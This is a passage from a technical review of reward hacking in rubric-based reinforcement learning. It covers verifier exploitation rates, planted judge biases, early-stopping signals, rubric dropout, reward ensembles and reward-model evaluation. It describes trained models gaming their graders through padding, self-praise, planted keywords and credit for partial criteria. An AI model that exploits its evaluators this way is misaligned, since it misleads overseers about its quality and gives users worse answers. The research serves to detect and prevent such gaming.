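A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for naming the likely cause and −2 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that only advises urgent care gets 5 points for that and 2 for not recommending the drug, so it scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. All the weights in these training rubrics were positive, however, so even prohibitions were written as positive criteria, such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria."

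One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, as the verifier, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger OpenAI model with open weights. The held-out panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the starting model's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier's agreement on these answers was 92.1% for both domains.

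To find out what training was teaching the model, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. They took the criteria that the verifier credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate. An invented rubric for a question about chest pain shows how the count works:

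| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Judges who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent care | 5 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Explains why the pain could be serious | 4 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Lists three warning signs | 3 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Names the likely cause | 3 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |

The new credits have a total weight of 12, and the panel unanimously rejects credits with a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 33%. The last criterion doesn't count because its credit is old. The third counts as correct because one judge accepts it, but a majority vote would reject it and raise the rate to 58%. The unanimity rule therefore keeps the estimate low. Under this rule, any flaw GPT-5.4 shares with the two OpenAI verifiers would hide exploitation rather than exaggerate it.

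### Credits that the panel rejects

With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

These rates need a baseline, because a verifier makes mistakes even when no model is trained against it. On the starting model's medical answers, the weak verifier wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. Those answers met only about 29% of the criteria, so roughly 31% of the verifier's credits were wrong before training. The same calculation gives about 16% for the strong verifier, which is close to its exploitation rate in medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that stronger verification reduces exploitation without eliminating it, but the strong verifier's flat rate is weak evidence that the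 model learned to exploit its errors. The weak verifier's exploitation rate rose to 65%, which is much harder to explain as ordinary error.

Even training with the weak verifier produced some transfer. The medical score, calculated by the reward formula with the panel's unanimous verdicts in place of the verifier's, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about step 250. It then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the reward from the training verifier kept rising. The larger Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

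The researchers checked the medical runs on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training verifier nor a panel member, graded answers to 1,000 of them. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing 19% of the gain by the paper's own scores, although the paper reports 25%. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. This supports the panel's results for the weak verifier, since the prompts, rubrics and grader were all different. But HealthBench also scores answers criterion by criterion, so it can't show whether this method misses something.

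In all, the four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described why each one was wrong, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions:

- In 36.0% of cases, the verifier accepted part of a criterion as the whole, for example crediting two warning signs when the criterion required three.
- In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied, or a claim that lacked the required reason or qualification.
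- In 29.4%, it accepted a related concept or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues take this similarity as a sign of limits common to rubric verification. It may partly result from using one model to describe every error.

### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

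Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. The same study proposes a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which compares the model's behaviour with and without the rubric in its prompt. The model first writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in view. It then computes how probable each answer is with the rubric and without it:

$$\Delta=\text{average of}\;\big[\ell_{\text{without}}(o)-\ell_{\text{with}}(o)\big]$$

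Here $\ell(o)$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $o$. If the typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.48, the gap shrinks to −0.04. A gap near zero means the model writes much the same without the rubric as it would with it.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop. Across the three model sizes, stopping at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training reward's highest point.

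The gap is a useful measure only if the answers written with the rubric in view stay good. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout. The starting model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score reached during training when the model could not see it. The starting model therefore already had much of the ability to satisfy the criteria, as expected under the second explanation for transfer.

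However, the gap measures progress on the rubric's criteria. With the strong verifier, it kept closing until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the starting model's medical answers to the trained model's.

### When the rubric is incomplete

For this comparison, the panel judged pairs of answers to 500 medical prompts, one from the starting model and one from the model trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. Leaving out ties, 432 prompts had a majority verdict both with and without the rubric. On 304 of those, most judges favoured the trained model when using the rubric and the starting model when not using it.

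The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A better verifier still reduced the loss in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong verifier, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons.

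Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Those that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It's much easier to list what an answer about anaemia in pregnancy should mention than to list every way it could mislead.

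During training, the weighted share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while that of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the researchers followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20).

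The share of false claims had almost no correlation with the presence criteria (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. If 5% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims contains one error on average, and an answer with 55 contains nearly three. The judges score correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so the longer answer loses about two points even though the same share of its claims is false. Whether it is worse depends on the use. A patient who acts on a single false claim is worse off, but a doctor who can spot the errors might prefer the fuller answer.

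These are correlations from single training runs, and the researchers didn't reweight the criteria to test the explanation. The pattern was weaker when they repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts. Judges without a rubric preferred the starting model on 57% of prompts, and overall quality fell by 0.24. The researchers link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. But the model had trained on the original rubrics in both comparisons, and these judges saw no rubric, so the smaller fall in quality must come from the prompts.

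The rubrics do seem to matter when the two prompt sets are compared. Majority verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of HealthBench prompts and 27.8% of the original medical prompts. Part of that difference may come from who wrote the rubrics. In *RubricBench* (2026), people choosing the better of two answers were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by humans and 61% with rubrics generated by a model. If a poor rubric can mislead people that badly, using a stronger verifier won't fix the rubric's flaws.

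### Planted biases in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of the text, so it's hard to trace a bad result to one flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a bias themselves in a test environment called CHERRL. One judge grades the answer against the rubric. A second judge checks for a chosen feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains it. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a fixed format. The experimenters record the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the total rises but the rubric score doesn't.

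They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering HealthBench questions, with one planted bias per run. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias while the rubric score levelled off or fell, though the timing varied widely. The odds ratio in this table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful ones.

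| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

Features that already accompanied good answers spread sooner, presumably because training rewarded them along with the answers. This pattern fits the covariance account, though six runs are few. Exploitation did not appear in the other two runs (blessings in the instruction task and format in the medical task). Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced those features there, so training had little to reinforce.

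These results for the models trained to follow instructions also show how a held-out judge can miss the damage. IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. On Arena-Hard, a language model compares pairs of answers to general requests.

| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
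| Particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The model that learned to praise itself scored worst on IFBench and best on Arena-Hard. Its lead over the starting model on Arena-Hard is tiny, so it is safest to conclude only that this judge's scores didn't reflect an eight-point drop in instruction following. Wang and colleagues think the pairwise judge may favour the same features as the planted bias. The model's score did fall on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, so a second held-out measure would have helped here. A second measure isn't always enough, however. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained models can earn high scores from both a strong reference judge and a different model acting as a second judge, without writing better text.

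Reading the outputs in order may reveal more than scoring them one at a time. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers from the training logs, without access to the separate bonus. It found the onset in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step on its own missed the onset in three runs.

### Biases of the judges without a rubric

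The judges who preferred the starting model could be wrong. The strongest reason to think so is the prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues gave them. It had no rubric for the particular question, but it listed five dimensions, including conciseness and relevance, and instructed the judges to score a long list with several errors below "a shorter response that is fully accurate". Training had produced long answers with more claims. A prompt that asked which answer would help a patient more might have narrowed the gap or even reversed it.

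The judges' own length bias is a less likely explanation. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judges, when human raters called a tie but a language-model judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. That bias would have favoured the trained model. Some scorers penalise padding instead, but in *Judging the Judges*, all five judges chose the longer answer at least 88% of the time when it was more complete. A judge that penalises padding therefore need not penalise useful content.

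Judge models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, with or without a rubric. This bias matters less when judges from other companies compare two versions of Qwen, but it would matter a great deal if the only judge were a copy of the model being judged.

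Each of the three panel judges preferred the starting model, on 68% to 73% of prompts. Because they agree, a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the result, but a bias shared by all three could. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether making judges agree more with each other also makes them agree more with human experts. They rewrote the parts of rubrics on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, a standard measure of agreement among the judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the margin Han and Kim had set in advance. *Rubric Dropout* likewise treats its stronger judge as the best available estimate of quality, not as the truth.

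Some evidence also supports trusting a verdict given without a rubric. In Yang, Chen and colleagues' *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had generated the answers at three intended levels of quality. Comparing answers directly recovered the intended order far better than scoring them with a rubric (average rank correlation 0.91 against 0.15) and took less than half the time. Language-model graders showed the same pattern. The intended order is a constructed standard, since it came from differences in the prompts, but neither grading method defined it.

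Judges without a rubric sometimes confirm gains from a rubric reward. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two such judges from different model families confirmed the improvement. They had a reference answer to check facts against, and they rated correctness, completeness and relevance. They did not separately rate conciseness, the dimension on which Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model lost most.

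### What human grading adds

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 individual criteria per domain. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages accuracy on the "met" and "not met" verdicts so that the more common verdict can't dominate. Perfect agreement scores 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong verifier about 80, and the weak verifier 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this test, the strong verifier was as good as the panel that checked it. The answers came from GPT-4 models that nobody had trained against these verifiers, so the test provides little evidence of the panel's accuracy on text shaped by such training. It also measured agreement on single criteria, not on whether an answer as a whole is better.

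Judges and experts can disagree about whole answers. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 American physicians to compare answers from three general models and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. The three general models also judged the same pairs. Judges and physicians generally agreed on the best system but not on the order of the rest, and the three judges' combined rankings had an average correlation of −0.067 with the physicians'. This figure is coarse because only four systems were ranked. OpenEvidence, whose tool ranked first, also ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it.

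The physicians were also biased towards longer answers. Every system won more often than it lost on accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer one. The physicians took about two minutes or less on half of the comparisons. Quick ratings by doctors might therefore favour the longer answers from Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model even if those answers were no more accurate.

Slower grading can distinguish gains from losses. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier. They penalised plans over 750 words. After about step 120, scores from a stronger held-out judge stopped tracking the training reward, so they used the checkpoint from step 100. Machine-learning experts then compared its plans with the starting model's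 for 100 research goals. Three experts assessed each pair, and each had 45 minutes per assessment.

| Question | Share preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
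| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

A rubric reward can produce text that careful experts prefer, at least when length is limited and training is stopped early. The experts also found the new plans needlessly complicated. The held-out judge's scores had already partly reflected this, falling on cost and effort as training went on while the training verifier's scores rose. On individual plans, a jury of three frontier models agreed only modestly with the experts (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That may be enough to compare two models over hundreds of plans, but not to decide which of two plans is better.

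No one has assessed Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers in this way. A useful assessment would have physicians check each claim without a tight time limit and separately judge whether the added material helps. Including shortened versions of the trained model's answers would show whether training had made the content worse or only harder to find.

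## Whether transfer can be kept while degradation is prevented

Goel and colleagues kept their gains by using an early checkpoint, saved before the held-out judge's scores stopped following the training reward. Early stopping works with any reward, but it needs a reliable sign of when to stop, and the model misses whatever it could still have learned from the reward. Several research groups have therefore tried changing the reward or the objective so that longer training does less harm.

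### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric that never changes rewards the same shortcut at every step. If one criterion asks for a well-organised answer and the judge accepts any bulleted summary, the model can collect that credit on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* tests a simple countermeasure, in which the training code leaves a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each step:

$$\tilde R(w)=\frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,s_k(w)}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

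$s_k(w)$ is 1 if the judge marks criterion $k$ as met by text $w$, $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, and $m_k$ is 1 if the code keeps the criterion and 0 if it drops it. The code always keeps at least three criteria. It uses the same selection for all 16 answers to a prompt, because GRPO compares these answers with each other and they would otherwise be graded on different criteria. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds almost no computation.

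Dropping a share $f$ of the criteria at random at each step multiplies every answer's expected lead over its group by $1-f$, so the reward favours the same answers on average, but it becomes noisier. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 3 points, one through a single criterion and the other by half a point on each of six. With $f=0.5$, the first answer's lead is 3 on half of the steps and zero on the rest, while the second's is usually between 1 and 2. Noise slows learning, so the model should learn single-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. The researchers offer this only as an intuition. The noise averages out over many steps, so we expect it to delay reward hacking rather than stop it.

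They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to prompts not used in training. The gold judge costs 20 times as much per token, which makes it too expensive to use as the training reward. The medical prompts came from HealthBench-Hard and the science prompts from ResearchQA.

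Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medical prompts peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A judge that scored too high by a constant amount would shift one curve but couldn't make the two move in opposite directions. Late scores in the table are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Domain and model size | No dropout, peak | No dropout, late | 50% dropout, peak | 50% dropout, late |
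|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in five of the six rows and lowered it in none, with little effect on the training reward. For the largest model on science questions, the gains were greatest on criteria that require real content. At step 600, the gold judge accepted 55.9% of the criteria about comparisons for the model with dropout and 41.9% for the model without it. Late in training, every science answer from the model without dropout reached the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

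Dropout did not prevent the decline, however. The largest model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In every row, the peak without dropout is higher than the late score with it. A team that can run the gold judge every 20 steps would therefore gain more by stopping at the peak than by adding dropout and continuing to train. Dropout is most useful to a team that has no reliable way to tell when to stop.

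Nearly all of these results come from single runs. The researchers repeated the 50% run for the medium-sized model on medicine, and the late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, against 23.2 without dropout. The apparent three-point gain in that row could therefore be chance. The seven-point gain on science is harder to attribute to chance, and the medium-sized and small models' science scores also rose.

Rubrics often state one requirement several times. If three criteria repeat it, dropping each with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight, and any that remains still rewards the shortcut. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the whole requirement disappears half the time. This raised late gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the largest figure comes from comparing block dropout with the weaker of the two repeated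 runs. Averaging both runs of each kind reduces that figure to less than 1 point.

Dropping too many criteria removes some that the model needs. On medical prompts, the largest model scored 27.7 late in training with a 60% dropout rate, slightly below the 28.2 it scored without dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most produced a still lower score of 27.0, perhaps because those are the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

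The gold judge also grades against a rubric, so these experiments can't show whether dropout helps when the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model lost most on conciseness, which their rubrics hardly covered. Changing how criteria are sampled can't reward a quality that none of them covers.

### Several reward models at once

Averaging the scores of several reward models should cancel errors that only one of them makes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining such an ensemble. The first is the mean, the second is the minimum, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalises answers on which the models disagree. With invented scores and a multiple of one half, they work as follows:

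| Answer | Five reward models' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Padded list that all five overrate | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks the overrated answer above the sound one, and the other two rules reverse that order. None of the rules detects the padded list, because the models give it similar scores.

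Coste and colleagues used the same design as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer and a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 caused no over-optimisation when the ensemble's scores were combined using the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did when they were averaged and the labels were noisy. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by as much as 75% over the average single reward model.

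PPO was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which removed much of the gain. In this setting, an ensemble therefore let the model move further from its starting point before the gold score fell.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained T5 five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size. They combined these into fine-tuning ensembles, whose members share one pretrained model, and pretraining ensembles, whose members don't.

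Eisenstein and colleagues also had to make the reward models' scores comparable. Preference training fixes only the difference between two answers' scores, so one model may add 5 points to every answer to a given prompt while another subtracts 3. The minimum would then always come from the second model. To prevent this, they added a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

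All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed in which answers they scored highest. When two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. On Reddit posts, a larger reward model used as the evaluator scored the selected summary above the starting model's in 85.3% of cases when the summary was selected by a single large reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with a pretraining ensemble. Under PPO, the evaluator's score eventually fell with many single models and some fine-tuning ensembles, but rarely with pretraining ensembles.

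Even the pretraining ensembles shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists grew to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied twice as much from the post. Summaries of news articles trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid getting them wrong. Every member of each ensemble rewarded these changes. The researchers suggest that reward models' scores differ mainly on answers near the border between good and bad, and that the models can all make the same mistakes when extrapolating to text unlike their training data.

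These shared errors may explain why the two studies differ. Eisenstein and colleagues looked at the text itself, whereas Coste and colleagues measured success with a gold scorer, a reward model trained on human preferences. If the gold scorer and the ensemble both rewarded lists, the extra lists would have counted as an improvement.

According to *UMM-RM* (2025), later work has reduced the computation that ensembles need, for example by sharing most of the network among the members or by averaging several reward models' parameters into one. But the members then usually share their pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found less effective than pretraining them separately.

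### A target for each reward

Combining different kinds of reward gives more variety than an ensemble of similar reward models. In the MT-R1-Zero experiments, adding COMETKiwi to the reward gave higher BLEU than training on BLEU alone. But different rewards stop tracking quality at different points in training, so no single stopping point suits them all. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) sets a target for each reward instead of maximising it.

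"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" describes training GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One was METEOR, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. The evaluation score averaged several held-out metrics of wording and diversity. Training on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, first raised the evaluation score and then lowered it. The paper calls the reward's value at the peak its proxy point. When the two rewards were used together, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points, because the rewards are correlated and training on one also changes the other.

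In one version of the method, the model stays as close as possible to its starting point while each reward $i$ must reach its target $\theta_i$. The weight $\mu_i$ on each reward changes during training:

$$\mu_i\leftarrow\mu_i+\eta\,(\theta_i-v_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the current average of the reward and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose METEOR's target is 0.22 and the step size is 10. At a METEOR of 0.18, the weight grows by 0.4, so training pushes harder to raise METEOR. At 0.25, the weight shrinks by 0.3, and if it becomes negative, training pushes METEOR back down. Another version doesn't allow negative weights, which makes training simpler, but a reward can then rise above its target while the model improves on the other reward.

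Moskovitz and colleagues report that the targets improved the evaluation score and that they could search for them within a single run by checking the score periodically. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model and finds the proxy point by comparison with a gold scorer.

Finding the proxy point requires measuring the target quality. The original experiments used the held-out metrics both to set the targets and to evaluate the result, so the metrics were no longer independent checks. A target also limits only how high the score goes, and a model can reach a METEOR score of 0.22 either by writing a good reply or by adding words that are likely to match the reference text. Staying close to the starting model makes adding such words less likely if the starting model rarely does it.

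### Updating the reward during training

A reward model learns from text written before reinforcement learning and then has to grade text that training has changed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, ran into this problem when translating Chinese video subtitles into English. They trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations from those of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model they wanted to improve, and it was right 99.5% of the time. Yet when they trained the Qwen2.5 model against it, the reward kept rising while the translations began to include content that wasn't in the original. By GPT-4o's grades, the gap between Qwen2.5's translations and GPT-4o's first narrowed and then widened.

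Their remedy alternates between training the two models. After each round, the translator produces new translations, and the reward model learns to distinguish these, and some from earlier rounds, from GPT-4o's. The translator then trains against the updated reward model. GPT-4o graded the subtitles out of 4, and nearly all of its own translations received the maximum. The translator's average grade was 3.13 before training and 3.26, 3.68 and 3.53 after the three rounds. Most of the gain came after the first update to the reward model. The grade fell after the second update, although the COMETKiwi score rose slightly. GPT-4o wrote the reference translations and also graded the results, so its grades may partly reward imitation of its style.

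For a second task, with texts from an annual translation competition, the researchers added a second output to the reward model that predicts BLEU. These are the results from English into Chinese:

| Training | BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| Supervised | 38.77 | 71.39 |
| Preference reward, round 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 |
| Preference reward, round 2 | 31.74 | 70.83 |
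| Preference reward, round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 |
| Preference and BLEU, round 1 | 34.76 | 69.12 |
| Preference and BLEU, round 2 | 38.62 | 69.72 |
| Preference and BLEU, round 3 | 39.39 | 72.60 |

With the preference reward alone, BLEU rose in the first round and then fell below its starting level, even though the reward model was up to date. Adding the BLEU prediction to the reward reversed the fall and also gave the highest COMETKiwi score. COMETKiwi was not part of either reward, so in this case the combined reward kept the transfer through three rounds.

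The gain didn't extend to other languages. On English to German translation, which wasn't part of the training, the model trained with the combined reward fell from 27.23 to 25.25 BLEU and from 71.53 to 68.74 on COMETKiwi. Supervised training lowered both scores more, to 22.16 BLEU and 67.88 on COMETKiwi.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates the reward before a round ends. Its reward model also receives the language model's internal activations, which differed clearly between a few over-optimised answers and normal ones. In one case, a conventional reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

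An updated reward model can correct only the errors that its new training data reveal. In subtitle translation, the standard was always GPT-4o, so if GPT-4o mistranslated an idiom, the reward model would have learned to prefer the mistake. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots. In the simulations of repeated retraining, the benefit levelled off after three rounds, which also suggests that updating has limits.

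### Training for the worst case

If designers know only how strongly the proxy correlates with true quality on the starting model's texts, they can train the model to maximise the lowest true reward consistent with that correlation. Liu and colleagues do this by using their bound on the loss of quality, discussed earlier, as the training objective.

The worst-case reward follows the proxy as far as the correlation requires. Beyond that, it gives low scores to texts that training has made more common than their proxy scores explain. This reward changes as the model changes, so the model can't keep relying on one trick. To estimate how much more common each kind of text has become, the researchers train a second network to distinguish the trained model's output from the starting model's.

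The method depends on the assumed correlation, as the earlier example with keyword lists shows. Suppose designers increase λ in that example and stop where the bound is highest. The true correlation is 0.85, and mean quality starts at 0.59.

| Assumed correlation | λ at which training stops | Mean quality at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

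When the correlation is estimated correctly, the bound peaks at almost the same point as quality. A large underestimate loses more than half of the possible gain, but even a small overestimate does far more harm here, because training continues until keyword lists make up more than 90% of the output.

Designers rarely know the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.4 for their language-model experiment, which gave the best worst-case result. They concede that when the correlation is unknown, it is hard to say which worst case is meaningful. The proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and the true reward came from a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method had a better worst-case score than an ensemble, which improved the true reward only a little over the starting model. This lead is expected, since the method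 trains for the worst-case score. On the true reward, they describe the method only as competitive with the alternatives.

### Whether tests of reward models predict the outcome

It would take less compute to identify a bad reward model before training against it. Benchmarks for reward models usually measure accuracy, which is how often the model scores the better of two answers higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on existing benchmarks correlated only weakly with the quality of the models that training produced. An earlier study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), also found a weak positive correlation, and reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different results.

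In the keyword example, when the starting model writes two summaries and one is better, the reward scores the better one higher 98% of the time. Yet optimising that reward fills the output with keyword lists. The subtitle reward model was 99.5% accurate and failed in much the same way.

Kim and colleagues examined which test designs best predict how much a reward model will be over-optimised, and make three recommendations:

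- The better and worse answers in a test should differ as little as possible except in correctness, so that a reward model can't succeed by preferring the longer or tidier one.
- Each test should compare many good answers with many bad ones, instead of a single pair.
- The answers should come from a variety of models, because training will produce text unlike any one model's.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* supports the second point, since adding answers per prompt helped more than adding prompts when the budget was fixed. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach and built a statistical model that predicts the quality of the trained language model from tests of the reward model that take less compute.

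Kim and colleagues found, however, that test designs correlating extremely highly with over-optimisation were worse at predicting performance on some tasks. And a reward that gives every text the same score can't be over-optimised, but also can't improve anything. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using the degree of over-optimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the final aim.

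### Choosing a stopping point and held-out metrics

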